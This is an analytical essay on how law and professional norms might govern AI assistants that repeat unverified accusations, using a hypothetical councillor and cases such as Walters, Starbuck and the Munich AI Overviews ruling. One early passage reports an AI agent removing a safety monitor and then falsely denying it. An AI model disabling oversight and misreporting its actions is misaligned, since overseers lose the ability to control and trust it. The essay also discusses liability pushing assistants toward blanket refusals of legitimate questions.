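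The Reyes case is one of the difficult cases because some of the five values conflict. Honesty favours telling the user about the post and its weakness. So does human agency, because a voter can use the information. Harm minimization favours leaving the accusation out. Journalists have the same problem, since under the SPJ code they should both seek the truth and minimize harm. AP deals with it by adding narrow rules, such as its ban on quoting unidentified posters, and an AI company could do the same.

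Written rules don't guarantee good conduct either. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the rewrite, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One incident doesn't establish how often models do this, but a false denial is a serious breach of candor.

Other companies' documents offer less on this subject. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026), a draft code for its own models. The code focuses on human control and is meant to guide models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It also bars models from hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). That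 rule requires a form of candor, but about the model's own thinking rather than the source of a claim about someone else.

In 2025, Google's guidelines for its Gemini app covered factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. They did not list reputation, which is what Reyes stands to lose. Musk's company xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts that year. For a short time in July, one prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". The company removed the line after Grok praised Hitler on X, so such a brief sourcing rule was evidently not enough.

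### People outside the conversation

A sceptic can object that professional duties depend on relationships an assistant doesn't have. A lawyer has a client and a court, a journalist has a public, and a minister answers to Parliament, whereas an assistant has a user who may leave after one question.

Supporters of fiduciary duties reply that the user is enough like a client for those duties to apply. That may be right, but it supports only duties to the user. A better reply is that many professional duties protect people who aren't clients. Lawyers can't lie to the other side, and they owe a court candor even when it hurts their client. AP reporters must try to get a response from the people they accuse. The objection therefore weakens the case for a duty of loyalty far more than the case for rules borrowed from journalism.

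The sceptic could answer that journalists have these duties because they write for thousands of people, while a chat has a single reader. That is a fair point about one chat, but if a thousand residents ask about Reyes before an election and get similar answers, the accusation has spread as widely as if a small local newspaper had printed it. Reyes would be worse off in one respect, because there would be no published article to complain about.

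A duty of care need not make an assistant overprotective. Erickson considers a user who wants advice on vaping, and concludes that a good adviser could explain the risks and still provide the information. OpenAI takes a similar position in its new Spec, warning that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted by Mowshowitz). In the Reyes case, respect for the user's autonomy is a reason to mention the post when the user asks directly about a bribe. But the user's right to risk their own health doesn't include a right to risk Reyes's reputation.

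### No licence to lose

Professional rules also work because professionals are penalised for breaking them. On TeachPrivacy, Solove points out that doctors and therapists train for years, need licences and have well-established legal responsibilities, while AI has none of these. He sees this as a reason to regulate AI companies. A sceptic could instead conclude that the duties make no sense without the penalties. A model can't pay a fine like the one in *Mata*, and having to write a letter of apology wouldn't punish it.

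A licence isn't essential, though, since reporters and people who represent themselves in court have duties without one. Like lawyers, they can lose money or a job. An AI company can lose money too, which is a good reason to place the duty on the company, as Erickson does.

The penalty would have to be larger, because a $5,000 fine would not deter a large AI company. Companies also have commercial reasons to resist the duty. Erickson expects that admitting doubt or telling users they are wrong could reduce engagement in the short run. Sharma's proposal would at least give someone inside the company a personal reason to object. The duty could also borrow Rule 11's signature requirement, requiring a named executive to certify that the company tested how its assistant handles accusations.

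Erickson also answers the objection that an assistant is a tool, and that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer or a stove. Erickson argues that an assistant plays the part of an adviser and gives personal advice on almost any subject, so its makers should owe users more than a hammer manufacturer does. This is reasonable, but the extra duty doesn't have to be a professional one. It could come from ordinary negligence law, which already applies to carmakers, or from a new duty written for AI.

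Cost is a more practical objection. Erickson replies that law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaint, yet they manage to meet their duties. But an assistant answers far more questions than they do. A reporter calls Reyes once before publishing a story. An assistant couldn't call every time somebody asked, and if it did, Reyes would soon stop answering. A company can afford duties that it can build into its product once, such as labels, links to sources and a policy on anonymous accusations. An assistant can also search the council's minutes cheaply, and faster than any reporter. Finding the bookkeeper and persuading them to talk is much harder to automate.

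## The case for a new truth duty, and the case for ordinary law

The rules for lawyers, journalists and legislators predate chatbots, and two groups of scholars propose alternatives to them. One group wants a new duty written for AI, which could be stricter than any duty people owe each other in conversation. The other thinks defamation and negligence law already cover AI companies, and that special rules would do more harm than the falsehoods they prevented.

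### Truthfulness instead of honesty

Evans and colleagues, who proposed the ban on negligent falsehoods, distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest AI system states only what it believes, while a truthful one states only what is true, or very nearly so. People mostly expect honesty from each other rather than truthfulness, because nobody can always be right.

But honesty is hard to enforce on a machine. Researchers often can't tell what a system believes, or whether it believes anything. A network of connected AI systems could produce a false output even though no component contradicted its own beliefs, much as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who doesn't know the facts. And if training rewards a system both for honesty and for some profitable falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

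Evans and colleagues would judge an AI system by its statements, without requiring proof that it meant to deceive or that anyone was harmed. The tolerable risk of error would vary with the subject, and a statement that is probably true can still fail the standard if it sounds far more certain than the evidence allows. The developer would be responsible for falsehoods caused by poor design, and the business using the system would be responsible for those caused by the instructions it gave.

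### Why AI might owe more than people do

Part of the argument for a new truth duty is that the usual restraints on liars work badly on machines. Many laws against lying require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a chatbot, and a chatbot doesn't lose friends when it lies. A person who wants to spread a lie widely usually needs helpers, any of whom might refuse or tell a reporter. With an AI system that will lie, that person needs only computing power, and can blame any lie that is discovered on a malfunction.

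High standards of truthfulness would also be easier for AI systems to meet, and easier to enforce, than the same standards for people. Most people would find it exhausting to avoid every negligent falsehood, including white lies, and enforcing such a rule would take constant surveillance. A company can test an AI system before release and record its answers afterwards. The system can also admit doubt or decline to answer, so it doesn't need to know everything to meet the standard.

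Evans and colleagues doubt that customer demand would be enough to make AI truthful without new rules, because buyers can't detect many falsehoods and because much of the benefit of trustworthy AI goes to people who didn't pay for it. They compare the problem to corruption, which persists in many countries even though customers would rather deal with clean companies. Customer demand helps Reyes even less, because Reyes isn't the customer when someone else asks the question.

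### How a body would judge a statement

Under the proposal, certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on challenged statements. Governments or the industry could run these institutions.

An adjudicator would first work out what a statement means to its readers. "Reyes has been linked to a bribe" could mean that somebody has made an accusation or that there is evidence. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each reading an accuracy score between 0 and 1, then weighting it by how likely readers are to take the statement that way. Suppose 30% of readers see only an accusation, which scores 1, and 70% see evidence, which scores 0.1. The overall score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. If the pass mark were 0.5, the statement would fail, although one of its readings is true.

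The adjudicator would then ask whether an AI system could have done better. One method is to have a panel of benchmark systems score the same statement. If the adjudicator and the panel both score it below the pass mark, the statement counts as negligent. The abilities of the system that made the statement don't matter, since otherwise companies would have a reason to release weak systems. As the benchmark systems improve, the standard rises. Cheap software could handle most disputes, and expert panels or juries could handle the few that need a full investigation.

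This approach suits unverifiable claims well. The adjudicator only has to decide whether the assistant sounded surer than the evidence allowed, not whether Reyes took the money. An assistant that flatly denied the bribe would also fail. A libel court has a harder task because it may have to decide the case on the burden of proof.

The standard's weakness is that it almost never requires an assistant to disclose anything. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system that stays silent breaks no rule, so they also want developers to aim for useful answers. They rely on follow-up questions too, though these help only users who think to ask them. For example, a user who has read that an anonymous poster accused Reyes could ask, "Would I change my mind if I researched this for a day?" A truthful assistant would then have to admit how thin the evidence is or refuse to answer, and a refusal ought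 to make the user suspicious.

### Careless speech and the gaps in EU law

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, address a broader problem, which they call "careless speech". The term covers text that answers a factual question, that an average user would reasonably take as truthful, and that has at least one of several faults. These include errors and inventions, but also one-sided sources, missing context, no sign of doubt, and absent or irrelevant references, so an answer can be careless even if every statement in it is accurate.

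In December 2023 the researchers asked Microsoft's Bing, which then ran on GPT-4, why Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but Bing described a scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump. It had mixed up the two men. The researchers worry more about small errors that only an expert would catch. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up words one at a time and putting them into English sentences. The pages had few readers who knew enough Scots to notice. When the researchers later asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it also treated the language as English with an accent.

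Libel injures a particular person, who can sue, while careless speech mostly damages public knowledge a little at a time. No single reader loses enough to go to court. Wachter and colleagues compare this gradual damage to environmental harm. They leave acute injuries such as libel to existing law, so the duty they propose would mainly protect the people asking about Reyes.

A search of EU law as it stood in 2024 found no general duty to tell the truth. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects unproven and even incorrect statements, unless they infringe someone else's rights. The AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are dealing with a chatbot, but this doesn't help users judge whether its answers are true. The draft product liability rules, which the EU adopted later that year, mainly covered death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A separate proposal on AI liability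 would have required claimants to prove a concrete harm, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that only host other people's content, and in return they must act against illegal material once they know about it. Wachter and colleagues argue that the Act leaves a gap because a company whose model generates the content has neither this protection nor these duties. However, *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the Act may reach a chatbot built into a platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

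The most promising precedent they found is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete, which had added "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a certain businessman's name. The court held that this infringed his rights, even though the suggestions reflected what other users had searched for, because people expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name. Google didn't have to filter suggestions in advance, but once someone told it about an infringement, it had to prevent similar ones.

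### Why archives and libraries?

Wachter and colleagues also considered borrowing duties from established professions. Software engineers and data scientists have no binding professional standards. Journalism looked more plausible, since European courts define journalists broadly enough to include a blogger with 2,000 YouTube subscribers. But treating AI companies as the press raises the same unsettled questions as treating social media companies as publishers.

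They concluded that archives and libraries fit best, because people use AI models as they use reference collections, to look up facts on any subject. Many European countries have laws requiring archives to keep accurate records. The duty would also require a wide range of sources and open access. Science and education also offer models for the duty. A UNESCO recommendation asks academics to respect evidence and not to mislead the public about their expertise when they speak outside their field. Human rights judges have held that schools must teach in an "objective, critical and pluralistic" way.

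An archive is partly a good model for handling the post about Reyes. It can keep a false letter without vouching for it, because the catalogue records who wrote the letter and how the archive got it. But readers have to request the letter, and archives often close files about living people for decades, whereas an assistant offers its summary to anyone who types in a name. The comparison is therefore a much stronger argument for labelling the post than for mentioning it at all.

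### Who would decide what is true?

The most serious objection to a truth duty is that whoever defines truth gains power over everyone who relies on AI. Evans and colleagues raise this objection themselves, alluding to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint friendly adjudicators, and their rulings could last for years if later adjudicators treated them as precedents or used AI systems that had passed the earlier tests. Honest adjudicators could also be wrong. In mid-2020, for example, a health agency that wanted its AI to tell people Covid was airborne would have had trouble proving it.

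In reply, they would let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, and would see it as a warning sign if an opinion were banned even with a caveat. They want adjudicators to re-examine the evidence rather than rely on precedent. They also suggest several separate bodies or a decentralized one modelled on Wikipedia, though they admit that having more bodies creates more chances for someone to capture one. Wachter and colleagues also insist that no single public or private body should be the only judge of truth.

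The reply works fairly well for Reyes, because the adjudicator rules on the assistant's confidence, not on Reyes's guilt. But it doesn't remove politics, because somebody still has to decide how strong a caveat must be. A council majority with influence over the adjudicator could demand longer caveats for accusations against its own members than against its rivals.

### The case for leaving the law alone

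*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that protecting the future from new laws matters more than preparing the law for the future. It uses the elevator as an example. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to early accidents, and legislatures then added rules, some of which look silly now. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities with more than 50,000 people. The example is a little selective, since statutes of the period also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which most passengers would still want.

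Dickinson sees no need for a new legal category for defamation by language models. Drawing on the law professor Eugene Volokh, Dickinson points out that the law has never required the defendant to have written the offending words, only to have published them and been at fault. In 1983, a Georgia court held a phone company liable for misprinting a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

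An AI company could be at fault if its design was defective, meaning that a better one was available. It could also be at fault if the design was sound but the company kept publishing a statement after learning it was false, when it could have corrected it. ChatGPT once falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery. Under Dickinson's rules, a case like Hood's would depend on whether OpenAI could have built the model better and what it did after hearing about the error.

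Dickinson concedes that AI can make fault hard to find. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and crashes, it may be impossible to tell which of its makers' choices caused the crash. Existing law offers several responses. Courts can leave the loss to private insurance, or impose strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. They can also presume carelessness when an accident wouldn't normally happen without it, as English judges did in 1863 after a barrel of flour fell on a pedestrian.

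Dickinson also describes the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AI systems doing the same task. This is close to the benchmark panel that Evans and colleagues want. The two sides seem to disagree less about how to measure carelessness than about whether a specialist body or a court hearing a particular complaint should measure it.

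Not all of these remedies would help Reyes, who would have less chance of succeeding than the builder. The article discusses strict liability for physical injuries, but under *Gertz* American states can't impose liability without fault for defamatory statements of this kind. Reyes would also have to prove actual malice, which a defective design alone doesn't show.

The case against new legislation rests largely on how governments work. Dickinson argues that regulators can't gather enough information to write good rules for a fast-moving technology, that the largest companies will shape the rules, and that agencies struggle to update them. Both sides fear capture, though Evans and colleagues worry most about politicians and Dickinson about Google and Facebook. Courts have a similar weakness, because the law develops through cases brought by people who can afford to sue.

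Defenders of ordinary law also argue that adults have always had to judge gossip for themselves, and that AI companies' terms of service still require them to. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) quotes OpenAI terms that made users responsible for ensuring that content broke no law, but concludes that the provider must bear some responsibility. This seems right for accusations, because Reyes never agreed to those terms.

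### Harms that nobody sues over

The main problem with relying on ordinary law is that somebody has to bring a lawsuit. Reyes never sees the private chats, and a voter who changes sides because of a false rumour has no claim and may never learn that it was false.

Supporters of ordinary law could reply that Reyes, like anyone else, can check what the assistant says about them and then write to the company. If the company does nothing, it risks liability for continuing to publish. Dickinson adds that the law compensates only losses that somebody wrongfully caused. The reply is reasonable for a councillor who suspects a problem, although a check could miss it because an assistant's answers can vary from one chat to the next. But it doesn't help the voters, whom Wachter and colleagues want to protect.

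### Free speech and the cost of silence

In the United States, a general ban on negligent falsehoods would face a constitutional challenge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and the lead opinion invoked Orwell's Ministry of Truth. The government can punish defamation and fraud, which injure people in recognized ways, but a ban that required no proof of harm would go much further.

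Evans and colleagues respond that their standard would restrict only machines, so people could still say whatever they liked. But people have an interest in what they can hear, too. The EU's Charter protects the freedom to receive information as well as to share it. American judges haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech at all. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that such output is speech.

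Even without a ban, an assistant that cautiously avoids all unproven accusations hides the true ones along with the false ones. Mentioning an accusation does more good than harm on average if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, where *p* is the chance that the accusation is true, *B* is the benefit of telling voters about a true one, and *H* is the harm of spreading a false one. This means that *p* must be greater than *H* / (*B* + *H*). If spreading a false accusation does four times as much harm as revealing a true one does good, the accusation must be more than 80% likely to be true. If a clear caveat halves the harm without reducing the benefit, the threshold falls to about 67%.

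Nobody knows *p* for the post about Reyes, so the formula can't settle the case. It does show that people who favour silence must think either that such posts are usually false or that caveats don't reduce the harm much.

Liability also pushes companies towards silence, as Henderson and colleagues warned. This is because Reyes might sue if the assistant repeats a false accusation, but voters can't sue if it leaves out a true one. The losses can extend beyond local politics. Wachter and colleagues warn that filters meant to block hateful content can stop models from discussing genocide and other violence against minorities, which could gradually erase those events from the history people learn.

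A refusal can also reveal what it is meant to hide. If an assistant refuses to discuss bribery only when somebody has made an accusation, users will learn to take a refusal to mean yes. Evans and colleagues address this problem for personal information by recommending consistent refusal. To hide the post about Reyes, an assistant would therefore have to refuse the same question about a councillor whom nobody had accused.

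### Three answers about Reyes

Suppose a voter asks whether Reyes took a bribe. Under the standard that Evans and colleagues propose, the assistant could answer, "I don't know. One anonymous post makes that accusation, and I found nothing that confirms or refutes it." It could also decline to answer, but it couldn't say yes or no. If the voter asked only what is known about Reyes, the assistant could leave out the post or mention it with a caveat.

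The duty that Wachter and colleagues propose favours a fuller answer to the direct question. The assistant would link to the post, say that it is anonymous and describe where it had searched, because leaving out any of these could make the answer careless. Their view is less clear on the general question. Omitting the post might count as leaving out vital context, but so might giving one unsupported rumour a prominent place in a short biography.

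Ordinary law gives the company reasons to avoid some answers but doesn't prescribe one. Stating the accusation as fact would be risky, and under the republication rule, adding "an anonymous poster says" would not be much safer. A cautious company might have its assistant reply, "I can't help with allegations about private conduct." A bolder one might rely on the actual malice rule and describe the post, at least until Reyes complained. It would still have a reason to leave out the builder, who could win damages more easily than Reyes.

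### Facts that could decide between the views

The disagreement is partly about values, but the case for professional duties, for a new truth duty and for ordinary law also depends on facts:

- **Can an assistant tell that a claim is unverified?** If it can't, neither a professional duty to label doubtful claims nor a ban on negligent falsehoods can achieve much yet, and a court would struggle to call the design defective. If it can, companies have little excuse for leaving the label off.
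- **Do readers notice sources and caveats, and believe a claim less because of them?** Journalists' attributions, the caveats that Evans and colleagues would allow and the appeal to users' judgment all assume that they do. If not, the case for silence is much stronger.
- **Can a company make its assistant stop repeating a claim?** The professional duty of retraction requires this, and so does liability for continuing to publish after a complaint. A truth duty that companies enforce through testing before release depends on it less.
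- **Do the people accused find out?** Ordinary law works only if they do. Certifiers could test an assistant without waiting for a complaint, and a company that adopted newsroom rules could check its own answers.
- **How do companies react to stricter rules?** Supporters of both kinds of duty hope that companies will check more claims and label them better. Critics expect them to refuse more questions, including questions about people who really did take bribes.

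## Who counts as the speaker when an AI system repeats a claim

All three views assume that somebody is responsible for what an assistant tells a voter about Reyes. Lawyers, reporters and ministers rarely dispute that their words are their own, but an AI company can argue that the accusation came from the forum, that the user prompted it with a leading question, or that no employee ever saw the sentence.

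Under American defamation law, the liability of those who pass on other people's words depends on their role. A phone company that carries a slanderous call has almost no liability, because it neither chooses nor hears the words. A bookshop can be liable for a libellous book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book contained. A newspaper is responsible for everything it prints, though the person suing must also show that it was at fault.

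If an assistant is like the phone company, its maker owes Reyes no legal duty of candor, sourcing or retraction. If it is like the bookshop, its maker mainly has to act on complaints, which is close to the retraction duty. The legal case for all three duties depends on treating the assistant's maker as a speaker.

### Section 230 and generated text

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody who provides or uses an online service can be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Reyes can therefore sue the anonymous poster but not the forum, and courts have generally held that a forum keeps this protection even if it ignores a complaint. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court held that Section 230 also protected a user who had reposted another person's article in online newsgroups. Because the law suspends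 much of the republication rule online, AI companies would gain a lot if it covered their assistants.

A company loses Section 230 protection if it helps create or develop the content. Many courts ask whether the company materially contributed to whatever makes the content unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In a case about the housing website Roommates.com, a federal appeals court protected a text box in which users could write anything, but not search tools the site had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and whether people had children. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that a Google result wrongly suggested he had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google won because it had made only small automatic edits to other people's text, such as removing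 spaces.

Supporters of protection for AI companies say that a chatbot also works with other people's text. The Congressional Research Service quotes a commentator who argued in 2023 that ChatGPT was "entirely driven by third-party input", meaning the user's prompt and public information from the internet. Two federal trial courts had already protected search engines' automatic suggestions, because a suggestion showed only that other people had connected a name with a word. Germany's highest civil court took a different view of Google's suggestions in 2013. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) makes the more practical argument that excluding generative AI from protection could hold back innovation and cut people off from useful tools.

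Opponents reply that the program composes its own sentences, some of which make new claims. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites Eugene Volokh's good answer to the point about borrowed text, which is that people also build their sentences from words they have come across, and that doesn't excuse them when the result is libelous. Volokh also discusses this in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which treats AI-generated content as outside Section 230.

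The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, takes a position between these two. Its *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) argues that a company should be protected when its AI only gathers existing information, as a search engine does, even if that information is defamatory, but not when the AI fabricates something harmful. EFF admits that many outputs fall in between and wants courts to decide them case by case. By this test, the company would be protected if its assistant accurately repeated the post about Reyes, but not if the assistant invented a second bribe.

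EFF's test fits the statute better than an all-or-nothing answer, because Section 230 depends on who provided the information, not on who wrote the sentence. But an assistant can change a claim while repeating it, for example by turning an accusation from one anonymous post into "several residents say". That would make the accusation more believable and so contribute to the harm.

Even a company with a good Section 230 argument may now have to fight a long lawsuit before it wins. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *California v. Meta* that a company can't appeal immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns of long and costly cases for large and small services alike. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove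 The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is equally critical of the ruling. Such costs would add to the pressure on AI companies to have their assistants say nothing about Reyes.

### Walters and a reader who wasn't fooled

The two best-known American libel cases about chatbots have so far centered on questions other than who counts as the speaker. In 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT had told a journalist named Riehl, who had asked it to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. After more requests, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. No one had made that accusation, and Walters wasn't a party to the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found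 within about 90 minutes that the claim was false and never published it.

Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court at first refused to dismiss the case and gave no explanation. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: the output had no defamatory meaning, OpenAI was not at fault, and Walters could recover no damages.

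On meaning, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up and had seen repeated disclaimers. In passages of the order quoted by AEI, a Washington think tank, Cason also noted ChatGPT's more specific warnings to Riehl that it couldn't access the internet and had no information about the period in which the lawsuit began.

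On fault, Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product that OpenAI knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and had none. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to prevent errors and warn users as "industry-leading", and Walters didn't challenge that testimony. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI both on what the words meant to Riehl and on whether the company had been reckless.

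On damages, Walters admitted to having suffered no loss, and couldn't seek punitive damages without first having asked for a retraction.

Cason compared OpenAI with a publisher, so she evidently didn't see it as a phone company, but Walters would have lost however she classified it. Law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes the case as so weak that other courts can learn only a little from it. Goldman points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a claim, libel suits against AI companies have no future. He also observes that OpenAI, as the field's biggest company, more or less sets the industry standard that judges would apply to it.

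Reyes would lose a similar case if the only reader was someone like Riehl. The case would be stronger if an ordinary voter had asked about Reyes, received a confident answer with a link to a real forum post, and believed the answer. Reyes would still need to prove actual malice. The builder, as a private person, might need to prove only negligence, but would need an expert to explain how a careful AI company handles anonymous accusations.

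### Starbuck and the 22 outputs

A Delaware judge let a stronger claim against Google go forward on July 24, 2026. The plaintiff, Robby Starbuck, is a conservative activist and filmmaker. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 alleged AI outputs from August to October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says Google's AI made up all of these claims and the sources it cited for them. Google doesn't contend that the outputs are true.

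Starbuck hasn't proved anything yet. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. In Delaware, the plaintiff's success only has to be possible, which is an easier test to meet than the federal one. Adams wrote that she was not endorsing any of Starbuck's allegations.

Adams also didn't decide whether Google was the speaker. For this motion, Google accepted that an AI output can be defamatory and argued only that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged publication to other people, actual malice or damages. Section 230 therefore played no part. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams left the novel issues undecided.

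Starbuck's strongest allegation is that Google knew about the problem. In December 2023, Starbuck complained on X about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, and a Google employee contacted Starbuck the same day. Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 outputs came after the second letter. Adams hadn't seen the letters, but thought it possible that they identified the same false claims and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. That would be evidence of actual malice. When Starbuck sued, Google said publicly that the complaints mostly concerned Bard errors it had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

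Google also argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would rely on the outputs. Adams declined to consider them at this stage. Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any disclaimers and Google hadn't attached them, so Adams couldn't tell what they said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. *Walters* didn't help Google, because the Georgia ruling came after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the accusation, so Google can't win simply by showing that some readers doubted it, as Riehl did in *Walters*.

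Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the AI lied constantly except when it made this admission. Adams answered that she couldn't assume the AI never told the truth, and that it might conceivably track its users and count them correctly. She also let Starbuck rely on the AI's supposed admission that Google had deliberately biased it against people like Starbuck.

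A chatbot normally can't see what it has told other people, so the figure could easily be another fabrication. Starbuck's lawyers were also relaying a claim they couldn't verify. Courts can tolerate this at the start of a case because Google's records may later confirm or refute the claim.

Starbuck will eventually need clear and convincing evidence that particular people at Google acted with actual malice. His lawyer has acknowledged that it may be hard to identify two people who allegedly asked Starbuck about the AI's claims. Walters also survived an early attempt at dismissal and then lost.

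Suppose Reyes wrote to an AI company twice and then found that its assistant was still repeating the accusation. By Adams's reasoning, a lawsuit in Delaware could well reach discovery, and the company's logs might show how many voters had read the claim, which would partly make up for Reyes's inability to see private chats. But Reyes's letters would be weaker evidence than Starbuck's, because no company can check whether Reyes took cash, whereas Google could check court records for Starbuck's supposed convictions. A company that kept reporting the accusation but added Reyes's denial wouldn't necessarily be ignoring the truth.

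### Google's own words in Munich

The Landgericht München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, Germany, has directly answered the question that Adams left open. It held that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, are Google's own statements. The judgment is dated 28 May 2026, and the press reported it in June.

A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries had brought the case. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. One of its main sources was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers.

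The court gave several reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement. Google's AI had written it in its own words and organized it into a summary, a list of typical scams and advice for victims. Some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controlled the AI and could have compared the overview with its sources. A search engine can't reasonably check every page it links to, so German courts usually require it to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The judges saw no need to extend this leniency to overviews, because people can use the internet perfectly well without them.

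They were also concerned about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers couldn't sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the accusation, so if Google wasn't responsible for it, nobody was. This argument is persuasive for invented claims but much weaker when an assistant repeats something a real person wrote.

Google argued that the links showed readers that the information came from other people, and that users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that speakers don't escape liability just because readers could check what they say. It compared the overview to a headline that people read without turning to the article. It added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to open every link. The judges also noted that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable. They rejected links and general scepticism as a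 defence, but did not decide what effect a prominent warning would have.

The publishers had complained to Google on 2 February by letter, email and online form. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the email address they had used, and on 24 February it asked for more information. The judges suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but they didn't have to decide that question because Google had received one and still hadn't compared the overview with its sources.

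The ruling granted only an interim injunction, for which the publishers had to show that their case was credible but didn't have to prove it fully. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers lost on two statements, one of which did not appear in the overviews. Google told The Decoder that the overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). According to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, a news report from June, the company said it would appeal and the ruling was not yet final. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

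By this reasoning, if an assistant answered "Yes, Reyes is known for taking money", that would be the company's own statement. The judgment also dealt with claims even closer to the forum post. The overview had said that the publishers ignored written inquiries and kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. Google cited negative reviews on rating websites, but the court held that Google had to substantiate such damaging claims and that reviews by unknown users weren't enough. It also held that Google had made the complaints its own by rewording them.

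An AI company in Germany might therefore have to substantiate the bribery accusation, and one anonymous post wouldn't be enough. It is less clear how the judges would treat an answer that repeated the accusation without adopting it, by attributing it to an anonymous poster and adding that a search had found no support.

### Air Canada's chatbot

A company may also try to avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. Rivers (2024) rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small claims case in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, as long as they did so within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked in the same answer said the policy didn't cover requests made after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot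 said. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it "a remarkable submission".

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, not libel. It required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, and that Moffatt didn't have to check the chatbot's answer against another part of the airline's website. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

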